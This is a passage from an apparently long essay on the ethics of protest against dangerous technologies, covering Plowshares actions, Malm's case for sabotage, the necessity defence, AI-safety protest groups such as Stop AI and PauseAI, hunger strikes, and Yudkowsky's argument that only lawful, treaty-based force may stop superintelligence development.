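The political philosopher Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that people may sometimes break the law in ways Rawls's definition excludes. She calls disobedience uncivil if it is covert, evasive, violent or deliberately offensive. Someone who shelters refugees from deportation, for example, has to act secretly, because telling the police would defeat her purpose. Philosophers have long appealed to justice, fairness and the duty to rescue people in danger to argue that citizens have a duty to obey the law. Delmas claims that the same arguments support a duty to resist injustice, sometimes by uncivil means, even in fairly democratic countries. But she says resisters must respect other people's interests, above all in life and bodily safety.

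The duty of rescue fits catastrophic technology best, but it applies only when an act can actually save people. Breaking a machine that its owner will replace next month probably doesn't. Secrecy also makes the unilateralist's curse worse. Rawls's demand for openness partly remedies this, because a protester who gives her name has to defend her reasons to people who don't share them.

### The Plowshares movement

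Some pacifists have damaged property and then accepted their punishment, as Rawls required. On 9 September 1980 the Jesuit priest Daniel Berrigan, his brother Philip and six others entered a factory in Pennsylvania, damaged parts of nuclear warheads, and prayed until the police came. They took the name Plowshares from Isaiah's prophecy that nations would beat their swords into ploughshares. Small groups of Christians, many of them Catholic, have since carried out about a hundred similar actions in the United States and several other countries.

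The activists called their actions disarmament. Catholic opponents of the Vietnam War, including the Berrigans, had already destroyed draft files on the grounds that some property has no right to exist, and a warhead built to burn a city seemed an even clearer example. Governments had promised to disarm and were not doing it, so the activists believed somebody had to begin. The damage made no noticeable difference to an arsenal of tens of thousands of warheads, and the activists mostly did not expect it to. They meant it as a symbol and as obedience to God. They waited to be arrested because they wanted to take responsibility and explain themselves in court.

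American courts punished them far more severely than most nonviolent protesters:

| Action | Convicted | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 1980 | Eight people | Up to three to ten years; after a decade of appeals, a judge cut these to time already served |
| Missouri, 1984 | Four people | Eight to eighteen years |
| Tennessee, 2012 | Three people | About three years for an elderly nun and five for two men; an appeals court overturned their sabotage convictions in 2015, and they went free |
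| Georgia, 2018 | Seven people | Ten to thirty-three months |

A British jury took a different view of four women who damaged a military jet in 1996, when its manufacturer was about to deliver it to Indonesia. The women argued that they were preventing killings in East Timor, which Indonesia occupied, and the jury, in Liverpool, acquitted them. They could identify the aircraft, its buyer and a population already under attack, whereas an American activist who damages a warhead is trying to prevent a war that may never happen.

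The Plowshares movement has stayed nonviolent on the narrow definition of violence, and its members seem never to have injured anyone, though they risked being shot by armed guards. Because they acted openly and waited for the police, they were also unlikely to move on to more harmful acts. It is much less clear that they achieved anything. Nuclear arsenals have shrunk greatly since the 1980s, but treaties and the end of the Cold War explain this far better than the Plowshares actions do. Philip Berrigan spent about eleven years in prison. He would not have called those years wasted, since he cared more about being faithful than effective, but his standard is little help to someone who wants to know how to prevent a catastrophe.

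### Malm's case for sabotage

In 2007 the British novelist John Lanchester remarked how strange it was that climate activists had committed no terrorism, given what they believed was at stake. Critics now ask people in AI safety nearly the same question. Andreas Malm takes up Lanchester's remark in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021). He rules out attacks on people but thinks the climate movement should have started damaging property long ago.

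Malm begins by arguing that activists had marched, lobbied and blockaded for decades while emissions kept rising. He then disputes the history that advocates of nonviolence tell. The British suffragettes destroyed a great deal of property, and in his view, moderate leaders of the American civil rights movement gained from the authorities' fear of more militant groups. The evidence on this "radical flank effect" is mixed. Malm concludes that if governments will not forbid new fossil fuel infrastructure, activists should declare a ban themselves and enforce it by sabotage until investors decide that the risk is too high. He would also target luxuries such as large private cars, but not the sources of emissions that poor people need to live. He admits that destroying property is a form of violence, but insists that it is much less serious than violence against people.

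The Plowshares activists need only symbolic damage because they are appealing to the public's conscience, while Malm needs enough damage to change what companies do. He therefore has less reason to want saboteurs to wait for the police. The American activists Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, whom Malm admires, fall in between. They secretly damaged the Dakota Access oil pipeline during its construction, then publicly confessed in 2017. Nobody was hurt, and the pipeline still opened that year. Reznicek was sentenced to eight years in prison and Montoya to six.

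Critics of sabotage worry most about accidents. In August 1970, four opponents of the Vietnam War bombed an army mathematics centre at the University of Wisconsin in the middle of the night, expecting to hurt nobody. They killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist working late in the same building on research unrelated to the army. Malm can reply that careful saboteurs choose safer targets, as many have done. But a campaign large enough to frighten investors would need many saboteurs, and some would be careless.

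James Wilt, who reviewed the book in *Canadian Dimension*, complained that Malm ignored the consequences of the sabotage he recommends. Governments may respond with long sentences and surveillance that also affect peaceful campaigners. The public may turn against the cause. People whose friends have been imprisoned may then decide that damaging property was too timid. Malm does discuss the danger of a backlash, and argues that continued warming is worse. But sabotage could also make warming worse if it loses the movement public support.

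The argument is weaker still for other dangerous technologies. Carbon dioxide does cumulative damage, so keeping one power station closed for a year does a little good even if nothing else changes. Delaying one AI laboratory by a month may do no good if a rival develops the same technology first. Damaging a laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens could also cause the release that the saboteur fears, whereas a failed attack on a pipeline leaves the climate roughly as it was.

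### Necessity as a legal defence

Someone who breaks a neighbour's window to put out a kitchen fire has damaged property, but few people think she should be punished. Her defence would be necessity, or the choice of evils, which is the nearest thing to harm reduction in criminal law. American courts differ on the details, but generally ask a defendant to show four things:

- **Lesser harm:** what she did was less harmful than what she was trying to prevent.
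- **Imminent harm:** the danger was about to happen.
- **Causal effect:** she could reasonably expect her act to prevent it.
- **No legal alternative:** nothing lawful would have worked.

The person who breaks the window easily meets all four conditions, but protesters usually meet only the first. In 1985 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania refused the defence to the original Plowshares activists. It had recently held that the harm must be "clear and imminent", not debatable or speculative, and it doubted that damaging a few components could prevent a nuclear war. The danger that climate activists cite is better documented, but they still have to explain how blocking one road or damaging one pipeline will reduce it.

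The federal appeals court for the western United States went further in *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a case about protesters who disrupted a tax office to oppose American policy in El Salvador. The judges distinguished direct civil disobedience, in which people break the law they object to, from indirect civil disobedience, in which they break some other law. They held that necessity can never excuse the indirect kind, mainly because Congress can always change a policy, which gives protesters a legal alternative.

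This argument seems weak, because a legislature that could act but certainly won't is not much of an alternative. But the judges reasonably worried that if jurors could acquit anyone whose cause they found urgent enough, the verdict would depend on the jury's politics. An opponent of abortion who blocked a clinic could use the same defence as an opponent of nuclear weapons. The four elements are meant to limit the defence to emergencies that people of any politics would recognise.

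Protesters do occasionally succeed in court. In 2008 an English jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had damaged a coal-fired power station, after the climate scientist James Hansen testified for them. They relied on a related rule that allows people to damage property to protect other property. In 2019 an appeals court in Washington State ruled that Ken Ward, who had interfered with an oil pipeline, should have been allowed to argue necessity to his jury.

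In Massachusetts, a Boston judge found thirteen opponents of a gas pipeline not responsible in 2018 because of necessity. Common Dreams' *Hope in Northampton* celebrates a second Massachusetts case, in which four elderly protesters had refused to leave the lobby of an arms company. In December 2025, Judge Mary Beth Ogulewicz let them argue necessity and found them not responsible. The article claims that Thoreau's ideals have entered legal precedent, but a trial judge's finding does not bind other courts, and the ruling quoted in the article does not give necessity as the reason. The charges in both cases had also become civil ones, which carry lower penalties, and a judge may find it easier to excuse a protester when less is at stake.

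### The blockade of OpenAI

Stop AI set out to test whether the necessity defence covers action to prevent human extinction. On Saturday 22 February 2025, when OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters was closed, members of the group chained the front door and sat down outside. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder, said at the door that they had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* reported that police told the protesters they could continue on the public pavement a few feet away, and cut the chain when they refused to move.

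Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher, became the first member of the group to stand trial in the city. She told reporters that her lawyer would plead necessity. The defence had also subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoping to make him testify about the risks, but a judge quashed the subpoena, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her.

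The jury found Kaufmyn guilty of four misdemeanours, including trespass and unlawful assembly. Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of concerns about free speech. In June 2026 he sentenced her to fourteen days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least twenty yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she could work off her fines with 128 hours of community service. She began her jail term on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ* described her sentence as the first linked to a protest against AI.

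ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), an Israeli report, put the verdict down to the jurors' doubt that fear of AI justified breaking the law. Gazetteer SF does not mention whether the judge allowed them to acquit on grounds of necessity, so the verdict may show less about their view of the danger than either side would like. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said that the jury had rejected the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end". That is strong language for a sit-in outside a closed office, though a chained door can be dangerous if anyone is inside.

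Kaufmyn's case was strong on lesser harm and weak on everything else. She had told KQED that she saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, but courts usually require a harm to be much closer than that to count as imminent. Chaining a door on a Saturday could not stop anyone from training an AI system on computers elsewhere. As for legal alternatives, Kaufmyn herself now wants the group to concentrate on City Hall because, she told Gazetteer SF, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". Nagle (2026) reported in *Just the Docs* that four nonprofits asked a court in November 2026 to freeze frontier AI development at five companies. Their suit came too late to affect her trial and may well fail, but future defendants will find it harder to claim that they had no legal alternative.

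The blockade is easier to defend as civil disobedience in Rawls's sense than as an act of necessity. Reichstadter told KQED that the blockades had attracted attention around the world and led to the subpoena. Those effects came from conveying a message, which helps on Rawls's account, but a necessity plea requires the act itself to avert the harm. The AI researcher David Krueger has suggested that people may one day see Kaufmyn as the "Rosa Parks of AI risk". But Parks broke the segregation rule she opposed, while Kaufmyn does not object to trespass laws. Her protest was indirect, and the judges in *Schoon* ruled out the necessity defense for indirect protest, although their ruling does not bind California's state courts.

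Stop AI's organisers once hoped that a successful necessity plea would leave them free to keep blocking doors, but an acquittal would have applied only to the case before that jury. Their conviction does not seem to have deterred them. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, members blocked the entrance to its offices. Police arrested four of them and issued citations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*.

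### Three sets of rules

Reichstadter met his Stop AI co-founder, Sam Kirchner, who later broke with nonviolence and disappeared, through PauseAI. Morgan (2026) reports that they bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI's code of conduct does not allow. Stop AI prefers civil disobedience but shares PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence. Stop AI's website calls nonviolent resistance "the only answer".

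Pull the Plug, a newer British group, disrupts industry events. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion helped set it up, and that it wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how companies develop AI. Members once unfurled a banner at a dinner for technology executives and shouted until staff wrestled them out. One of the protesters, a bartender called Emma, said in Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* that she wanted to make executives "feel uncomfortable and get some answers".

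| Group | Rule on breaking the law | Typical action |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Forbidden | Lawful marches |
| Stop AI | Allowed if nonviolent | Blocking entrances |
| Pull the Plug | Supports direct action | Interrupting industry events |

PauseAI's rule is the easiest to apply, because a member does not have to judge whether her cause is urgent enough or her act mild enough. It also makes the group harder to dismiss as dangerous. But a rule of obeying every law would have ruled out Parks's protest, and it would leave members with little to do if a government banned their marches. Stop AI's rule allows more, so its members have to rely more on their own restraint. Pull the Plug's interruptions may cost a company less than a blockade does, but they fit Rawls's account less well in one respect. He thought that interfering with other people's liberties obscures the protester's message, and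 interrupting a speaker at a dinner interferes with the guests' liberty to listen.

It is too early to say which approach works best. One Pull the Plug member's outburst at a conference drew 153,000 likes on Instagram, but liking a post doesn't commit anyone to further action. PauseAI's weekly volunteer sign-ups rose to 681 when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. This is good evidence that a law-abiding group can grow quickly, though the news probably contributed more than the group's tactics. Despite their disagreements, PauseAI and Pull the Plug jointly organised a lawful march in London in February 2026, which about three hundred people attended at its peak.

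### Whether a hunger strike is persuasion or coercion

Hunger strikers usually break no law and harm only themselves, so even PauseAI's rule would not obviously exclude them. On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's offices, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet soon began fasts outside Google DeepMind in London. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025) reported that Trazzi fainted and stopped on the advice of two doctors. Reichstadter fasted for thirty days, until, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down". Neither company responded, according to Morgan.

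In late November 2026, Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic. By 2 December he had reached his tenth day, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026). He said he would stop if any one of eight conditions were met. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists the conditions, which range from a warning on every Anthropic product that "AI might kill everyone" to a treaty that halts AI development. He would also stop if his health fell below limits he had set, or if he found a better use for his time.

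Persuasion changes what people believe, while coercion gives them something to lose by refusing. A hunger strike can do both. It shows that the striker is sincere, which is a decent answer to critics who say nobody really believes the warnings, but it does not show that he is right. Trazzi's demand was close to pure persuasion. In *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he asked DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would halt development if all the other major companies agreed to do the same. Callender was more open about applying pressure, and said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go past forty days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. A company that gave in for that reason would be protecting its reputation, much as it might during a boycott, and few people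 object to boycotts as coercive.

A hunger strike exerts a different kind of pressure if the striker is prepared to die. In 1932 Gandhi began a fast to the death against a British plan to give India's "untouchables" separate electorates. B. R. Ambedkar, who led them and wanted the electorates, gave way within days. He obtained more reserved seats in exchange, but later called the fast the worst form of coercion against a helpless people. Gandhi had written that one should fast only against someone who loves one, to reform him and not to extort rights from him. Ambedkar did not love Gandhi, and he yielded partly because he feared that Hindus would take revenge on his people if Gandhi died.

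Nobody would massacre AI researchers' families if Callender died, and Anthropic is far from helpless. But its employees might feel responsible for a death they had not caused and could prevent only by giving in. A striker who publicly sets a limit on how much he will damage his health largely removes this objection, but he also loses most of his leverage because the company can wait until he reaches it.

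People who share the strikers' fears disagree about whether hunger strikes are worth the harm. In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, a forum discussion of Reichstadter's protest, one commenter thought the strike had no chance of coercing Anthropic, would impress only people who already agreed, and might encourage others to hurt themselves for attention. Another was about 90% confident that large nonviolent protests work, but very unsure whether the evidence for them extends to hunger strikes. The risk of imitation is real, since Reichstadter inspired Trazzi, who fainted within days.

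## The view that only lawful force is permissible

Kaufmyn's wish that legislators would stop the AI companies is indirectly a wish for force. If a company ignored a ban, officials would fine it and then seize its equipment, and police would arrest any executive who stood in the way. Many people who would never chain a door are comfortable with this. They think governments may use force under public rules to prevent a technological catastrophe, but private people may not, except perhaps in immediate self-defence.

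Yudkowsky defends this position in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he published in April 2026 after the attacks on Sam Altman's home. He wants an international ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, and accepts that governments might have to enforce the ban by destroying a data centre from the air. He also thinks private violence would be futile, but the position doesn't depend on that claim.

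### Force that people can avoid

Yudkowsky argues that people can do more to protect themselves from lawful force than from unlawful force, though he grants that a bullet makes the same hole whoever fires it. In a well-run state, a person can learn the rules, obey them, and expect not to be shot. Lawful force also comes from only a few sources, which for an American are the country, state, county and city. Nobody can learn the rules of every stranger who might decide that some kind of work deserves an attack.

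Laws can be predictable and still unjust. Yudkowsky's example is a peasant who must hand over two thirds of his harvest and gets little in return. The peasant is badly treated, but he can at least avoid violence by complying. This seems right, and it helps explain why most people feel less threatened by someone who campaigns for a law than by one who campaigns for attacks in the street.

Predictability can't be the whole difference, though. Suppose an armed group announces that it will attack anyone who trains an AI system above a certain size, and keeps its word. Its force is predictable, and a company can avoid it by training smaller systems, yet few people would say the group had a right to use it. Yudkowsky can answer that if one group may do this, so may a hundred others, and the list of sources of force is no longer short. That answer is good, but it doesn't explain why the list should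 include the government and not the armed group.

### Why the state should be the judge

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate physical force within a territory. Others may use force only as far as the state allows, as in lawful self-defence. Weber meant this as a description of states. By "legitimate" he meant roughly that people accept the state's claim, so even a brutal government can satisfy his definition.

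Thomas Hobbes gave an argument for this view in *Leviathan* (1651), which he wrote in response to the English Civil War. Without a common power, he argued, each person has to judge what his own safety requires and may act on that judgement. Even peaceful people then have a reason to strike first, because they can't be sure their neighbours won't attack. Hobbes's solution was for everyone to hand over that judgement to a sovereign. His description fits a dispute in which a laboratory's opponents and supporters each think that force would save lives. A sovereign could stop them fighting without being wiser than either side.

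Hobbes made two exceptions that are awkward for this position. He thought nobody could give up the right to resist a person who is trying to kill him, and that subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them. If a government can't protect its people from extinction, a follower of Hobbes might conclude that they no longer owe it obedience. But they would then return to judging for themselves, which Hobbes considered the worst condition, and they would be no safer from the technology.

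Immanuel Kant argued in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that without public law, however good people are, each will do what seems right to him and none will be secure against the others. Someone who imposes his own verdict by force subjects other people to his will, when all of them should be subject to a common law. This is perhaps the best reply to a sincere attacker, because it applies even if he is right about the danger. That also makes it hard to accept when he is right and the government refuses to act. Kant did accept it, since he denied that people have a right to rebel, though he defended their freedom to criticise their ruler in print.

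### Why the ban would have to be global

Yudkowsky's case for a treaty starts from the principle that who should regulate a product depends on whom it endangers. If it endangers only customers who know the risk, he would normally leave the matter to them and the company. If it may kill bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can try different laws. If it may kill people on the other side of the planet, governments have to negotiate. He puts superintelligence in the last category because a system built in Iceland would be as deadly as one built anywhere else, even if Iceland were the only place that allowed it.

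He reports giving this advice to the sponsors of a proposed American ban on new data centres, who later added a provision against exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, have tried to work out how much time a partial ban would gain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, it estimates that the next competitor would need a couple of years to catch up.

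A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that he was too dismissive of local efforts, since a delay gives governments time to negotiate and one country's law makes the next country's easier to pass. The objection is fair, because six months would help diplomats who were close to an agreement. It doesn't show that a local ban would be enough, but Yudkowsky sometimes writes as though a measure that is not enough on its own were worthless.

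### What Yudkowsky proposed in 2023

Yudkowsky first put the proposal to a wide audience in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, published in *TIME* on 29 March 2023. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the computations that produce the most powerful AI systems, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the largest clusters of AI chips, track every AI chip sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lowering the limit as training methods improved.

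He wrote that if intelligence agencies found a country outside the agreement building a cluster, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs, and that diplomats should make this explicit.

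In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky complains that opponents have attributed to him two phrases he did not use, "bombing datacenters" and "nuking datacenters". When he objected to the first, some of them replied that the difference was unimportant. The difference is important because "bombing datacenters" leaves out the treaty, the moratorium and the governments, so a reader could easily picture a man with a truck bomb. But the phrase accurately describes the last step, which would be an explosion in a building where people may be working.

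He did not propose nuclear strikes in *TIME*. The nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by the other country, and he says that conventional missiles would be enough to destroy a data centre. Shortly before the article, however, he was asked on the *Bankless* podcast to imagine a surviving world, and he wondered aloud how the United States and China might come to sign a treaty under which both would use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster. He later withdrew the remark and apologised, saying that he had been speaking off the cuff and did not endorse the policy. A commenter on the 2026 essay raised the podcast against him, then corrected the comment after another reader pointed to the retraction.

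### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' agreement turns the general idea into rules based on the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. Governments would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations, approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing systems, and developers could still build narrow ones, such as software for self-driving cars.

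Anyone who owned AI chips equivalent to more than sixteen Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips by tracking supply chains and electricity use and by following up on tips from whistleblowers. Governments would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. An executive council that began with only the United States and China would govern the agreement.

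Members would first withhold chips and chip-making equipment from countries outside the agreement. If anyone still tried to build superintelligence, members would use diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then turn to "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Scher and colleagues do not name those means in their main text, which summarises articles drafted in an appendix, but they compare them with past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. They concede that no government is yet willing to sign, and propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information.

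### Whether the proposal is a call for violence

After the attacks on Altman's home, Liron Shapira invited critics to argue that people like him had called for violence. Shapira hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at roughly 50%. John Alioto, an AI engineer with twenty-five years of experience, accepted, and Shapira published their debate with a transcript as *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* Alioto said several times that neither Shapira nor Yudkowsky was to blame for the attacks. But he called Yudkowsky's passage about airstrikes violent rhetoric, because an airstrike is violent and people work in data centres. He thought such language hurt the cause and that unstable people could misinterpret it.

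Shapira replied that supporters of any serious proposal for a law hope everyone will comply, and also describe what will happen to those who refuse. He considered the treaty the main point and the airstrike a minor detail, and said it was misleading to present the airstrike as the main point. He compared the policy to a rule that lets a guard shoot an intruder who is about to blow up a dam. Alioto answered that the shooting would also be violence, though justified.

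Alioto uses the word "violence" correctly under its narrow definition, since a lawful airstrike on an occupied building is still violence. But people usually understand "a call for violence" to mean that the speaker wants somebody to attack now, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a threat credible enough that nobody would have to carry it out.

Alioto suggested writing "sufficient enforcement" instead of "airstrike". He agreed that the phrase could include military intervention, but said he would not have objected to it. His wording may be more tactful, since some magazine readers are easily inflamed. But the policy would be just as violent, and voters would find it harder to judge. Countries would also find the penalty harder to avoid. Alioto thought Yudkowsky should have discussed airstrikes privately with presidents, but a country can't avoid a penalty that nobody has announced. Shapira worried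 that vague wording would lead to token sanctions, and that a government would happily pay a billion dollars for the chance to build superintelligence.

Alioto's better objection concerned countries that had never signed. He asked whether the coalition would bomb Paris if France stayed out and built a data centre there. Shapira had been defending a treaty that the world's governments adopt by an overwhelming vote, but the *TIME* article explicitly refers to a country outside the agreement. Shapira partly conceded the point and said critics could fairly call it lawless if the United States and China made a pact and then struck other countries. This matters because MIRI's draft begins with those two countries in charge, although its supporters expect nearly all other states to join.

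Kant thought that a person who refuses to live under common laws threatens his neighbours merely by refusing, so they may require him either to join them or to move away. This argument would support the coalition, especially as nobody can move away from superintelligence. But Kant did not extend it to states. He wrote in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that states already have laws of their own, so others may not force them into a larger union. A coalition that strikes a state outside the treaty is therefore not enforcing a law that binds its target. It may still be defending itself, but then it has to meet the conditions of self-defence and can't rely on the treaty alone.

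### Whether a global ban requires tyranny

Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known argument that some technologies might require much stronger government. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. He asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home from ordinary materials. A few of the millions of people able to do it would have wanted to, and cities would have been destroyed.

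Bostrom says that humanity lives in a "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably prevent small groups from committing crimes, the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that, for almost any act, somebody will want to do it. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless humanity leaves this condition. He thinks extremely effective preventive policing might be the remedy where individuals could cause the disaster, and effective global governance might be the remedy where states could. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim to know that it is true.

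To show what thorough policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officers intervene when software detects something suspicious. He does not recommend building it now, and he recognises that surveillance and world government could make a tyranny permanent. Officials could use such a system to find dissidents as easily as people building weapons, and under a world government the dissidents would have no other country to flee to. Kant similarly feared that world government would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Such a tyranny might count as a catastrophe, though people can recover from tyranny, unlike extinction.

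How much enforcement a ban needs depends on how many people could break it. Yudkowsky points out that hardly anybody could spend billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre. In the 1940s and 1950s, he notes, some people thought only a world dictatorship could keep every country from getting nuclear weapons. The weapons spread much more slowly than they feared, and ordinary people never had to answer to the International Atomic Energy Agency. An engineered pathogen would be harder to control in this way, because a biology laboratory is far cheaper than a large data centre and far more people can run one.

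However, AI may not stay so expensive. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years 1,000 chips could do work that once took 27,000, and eventually people could build dangerous AI on home computers. They say that monitoring everyone's computer would be morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, which is one of their reasons for restricting research. But enforcing that restriction would mean monitoring people. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, and governments would check on them through interviews, informants and intelligence gathering. This would be a much smaller burden than Bostrom's panopticon, but still a heavy one for those being monitored.

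Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers but argue that the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They also note that the American government already inspects nuclear sites, restricts the publication of nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own citizens. The surveillance example is less reassuring than they intend, because many Americans regard that surveillance as an abuse. Their comparison with the present course is more persuasive, but only to people who already think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon.

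### When the state is the lawless party

Yudkowsky limits his distinction to well-functioning states and says that not all countries qualify. A Russian reader wrote that his argument had at first seemed so unintuitive because the authorities in Russia write some laws so broadly that everyone breaks them. Almost any trade can count as fraud, for example, so officials can prosecute whomever they like and call it the rule of law. Citizens there can't avoid the state's force by obeying the law, so that force lacks the feature that was supposed to make it better than a vigilante's. The position is therefore better understood as a defence of rule-governed force than of whatever governments do.

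Charles I had governed England for eleven years without Parliament and levied taxes it had not approved. In January 1642 he entered the House of Commons with armed men to arrest five of its members, and Parliament then raised an army without his consent. Each side claimed to be upholding the law, and no higher authority could decide between them. The reader who cited this war as an objection to Yudkowsky sided with Parliament. Someone who thinks only the established authority may use force has to say that Parliament was wrong, and few people in Britain would now agree.

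In December 1648, Parliament's own army expelled members who wanted to negotiate with the king, and the remaining members set up a special court that sentenced him to death in January 1649. A war begun partly to defend established rules had ended with soldiers deciding which members could vote. Even so, Parliament was a public body with long-standing powers, and it debated its decisions openly. A few people who privately decide to attack a laboratory have no such powers and hold no public debate, so the case gives them little support even if Parliament was right.

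A more likely problem is that the companies a law should restrain will help to write it. Another reader asked what people should do "when the Law refuses to act", given how much money technology companies can spend on politics. The state would then be using force to protect the dangerous technology, with police guarding the data centre and arresting the people outside. Someone who values lawful force because it is predictable would find such a law as good as any other, since everyone still knows how to avoid arrest. But on a Kantian view the law should express a will that everyone can share, so a law that a few firms have bought has a weaker claim to obedience.

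When a government's claim to obedience is weaker, that can justify disobeying it by resigning, leaking documents, striking or blocking a door. Justifying violence takes a further argument, because people who think the law is captured may be wrong, and the losers of a vote often say that their opponents bought it. Yet if every peaceful method failed and the government went on protecting a project that really would kill everyone, people who accept only lawful force would have to let it continue. Yudkowsky can avoid this conclusion by saying that violence would fail too, but that reply isn't open to anyone who holds the position purely on principle.

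### Enforcing the ban against a nuclear power

Yudkowsky tests his proposal on North Korea, which he says has about fifty nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats explain that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the building with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, because its leaders know how that would end for them. But he would accept the risk rather than let North Korea break an arrangement that protects everyone.

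When *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter was alarmed that a prominent figure wanted governments to commit in advance to strikes, even on nuclear powers, and took this as a sign that people should be more serious about rejecting naive utilitarianism. The proposal is certainly vulnerable to the errors that affect any calculation with enormous stakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a rogue data centre has a 2% chance of killing all eight billion people and that a strike would remove the danger. The strike would then save 160 million lives in expectation. If it also had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill one billion people, it would cause 50 million expected deaths, fewer than the lives it would save. If the war would kill five billion, the expected deaths would rise to 250 million and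 exceed the lives saved.

Yudkowsky could object that this counts only people alive today, and that humanity could rebuild after a nuclear war but not after extinction. But the war might also destroy the governments that enforce the ban, and some survivors would still know how to build AI. The strike could then have caused mass death and only delayed superintelligence.

His main answer is that clear threats make strikes unnecessary. He blames the Second World War partly on Hitler's misreading of polite British warnings about Poland, and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 on a similar misunderstanding. A reader corrected the first story, pointing out that Hitler did consult his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop. Ribbentrop had convinced himself that Britain was bluffing, and he had the embassy in London send translations from newspapers that favoured appeasement. So unclear language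 was only part of Britain's problem, because the other side may prefer not to believe even a plainly stated threat.

The ban would also be hardest to enforce against the major nuclear powers, where it matters most. Yudkowsky says the force behind it has to be "uniform and universal", but a coalition that would bomb a data centre in North Korea might well hesitate to bomb one in Russia, which has thousands of warheads. If the United States or China broke the agreement, only the other would be strong enough to respond, and the response could start the war both have avoided since acquiring nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky notes that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against proliferation, despite hating each other, because each expected to suffer in a nuclear war. A ban on superintelligence would need leaders in Washington, Beijing and Moscow to share a similar fear, in which case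 they would seldom need to be threatened. A leader without that fear might think the others were bluffing.

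## States that strike first

A government that attacks another country's technology without an international ban relies only on its own judgment that the danger is grave and that nothing milder will stop it, whereas a coalition that destroys a forbidden data centre can at least say that most of the world agreed to the ban. But the government may be right, and an agreement may be years away.

### Pre-emption and prevention

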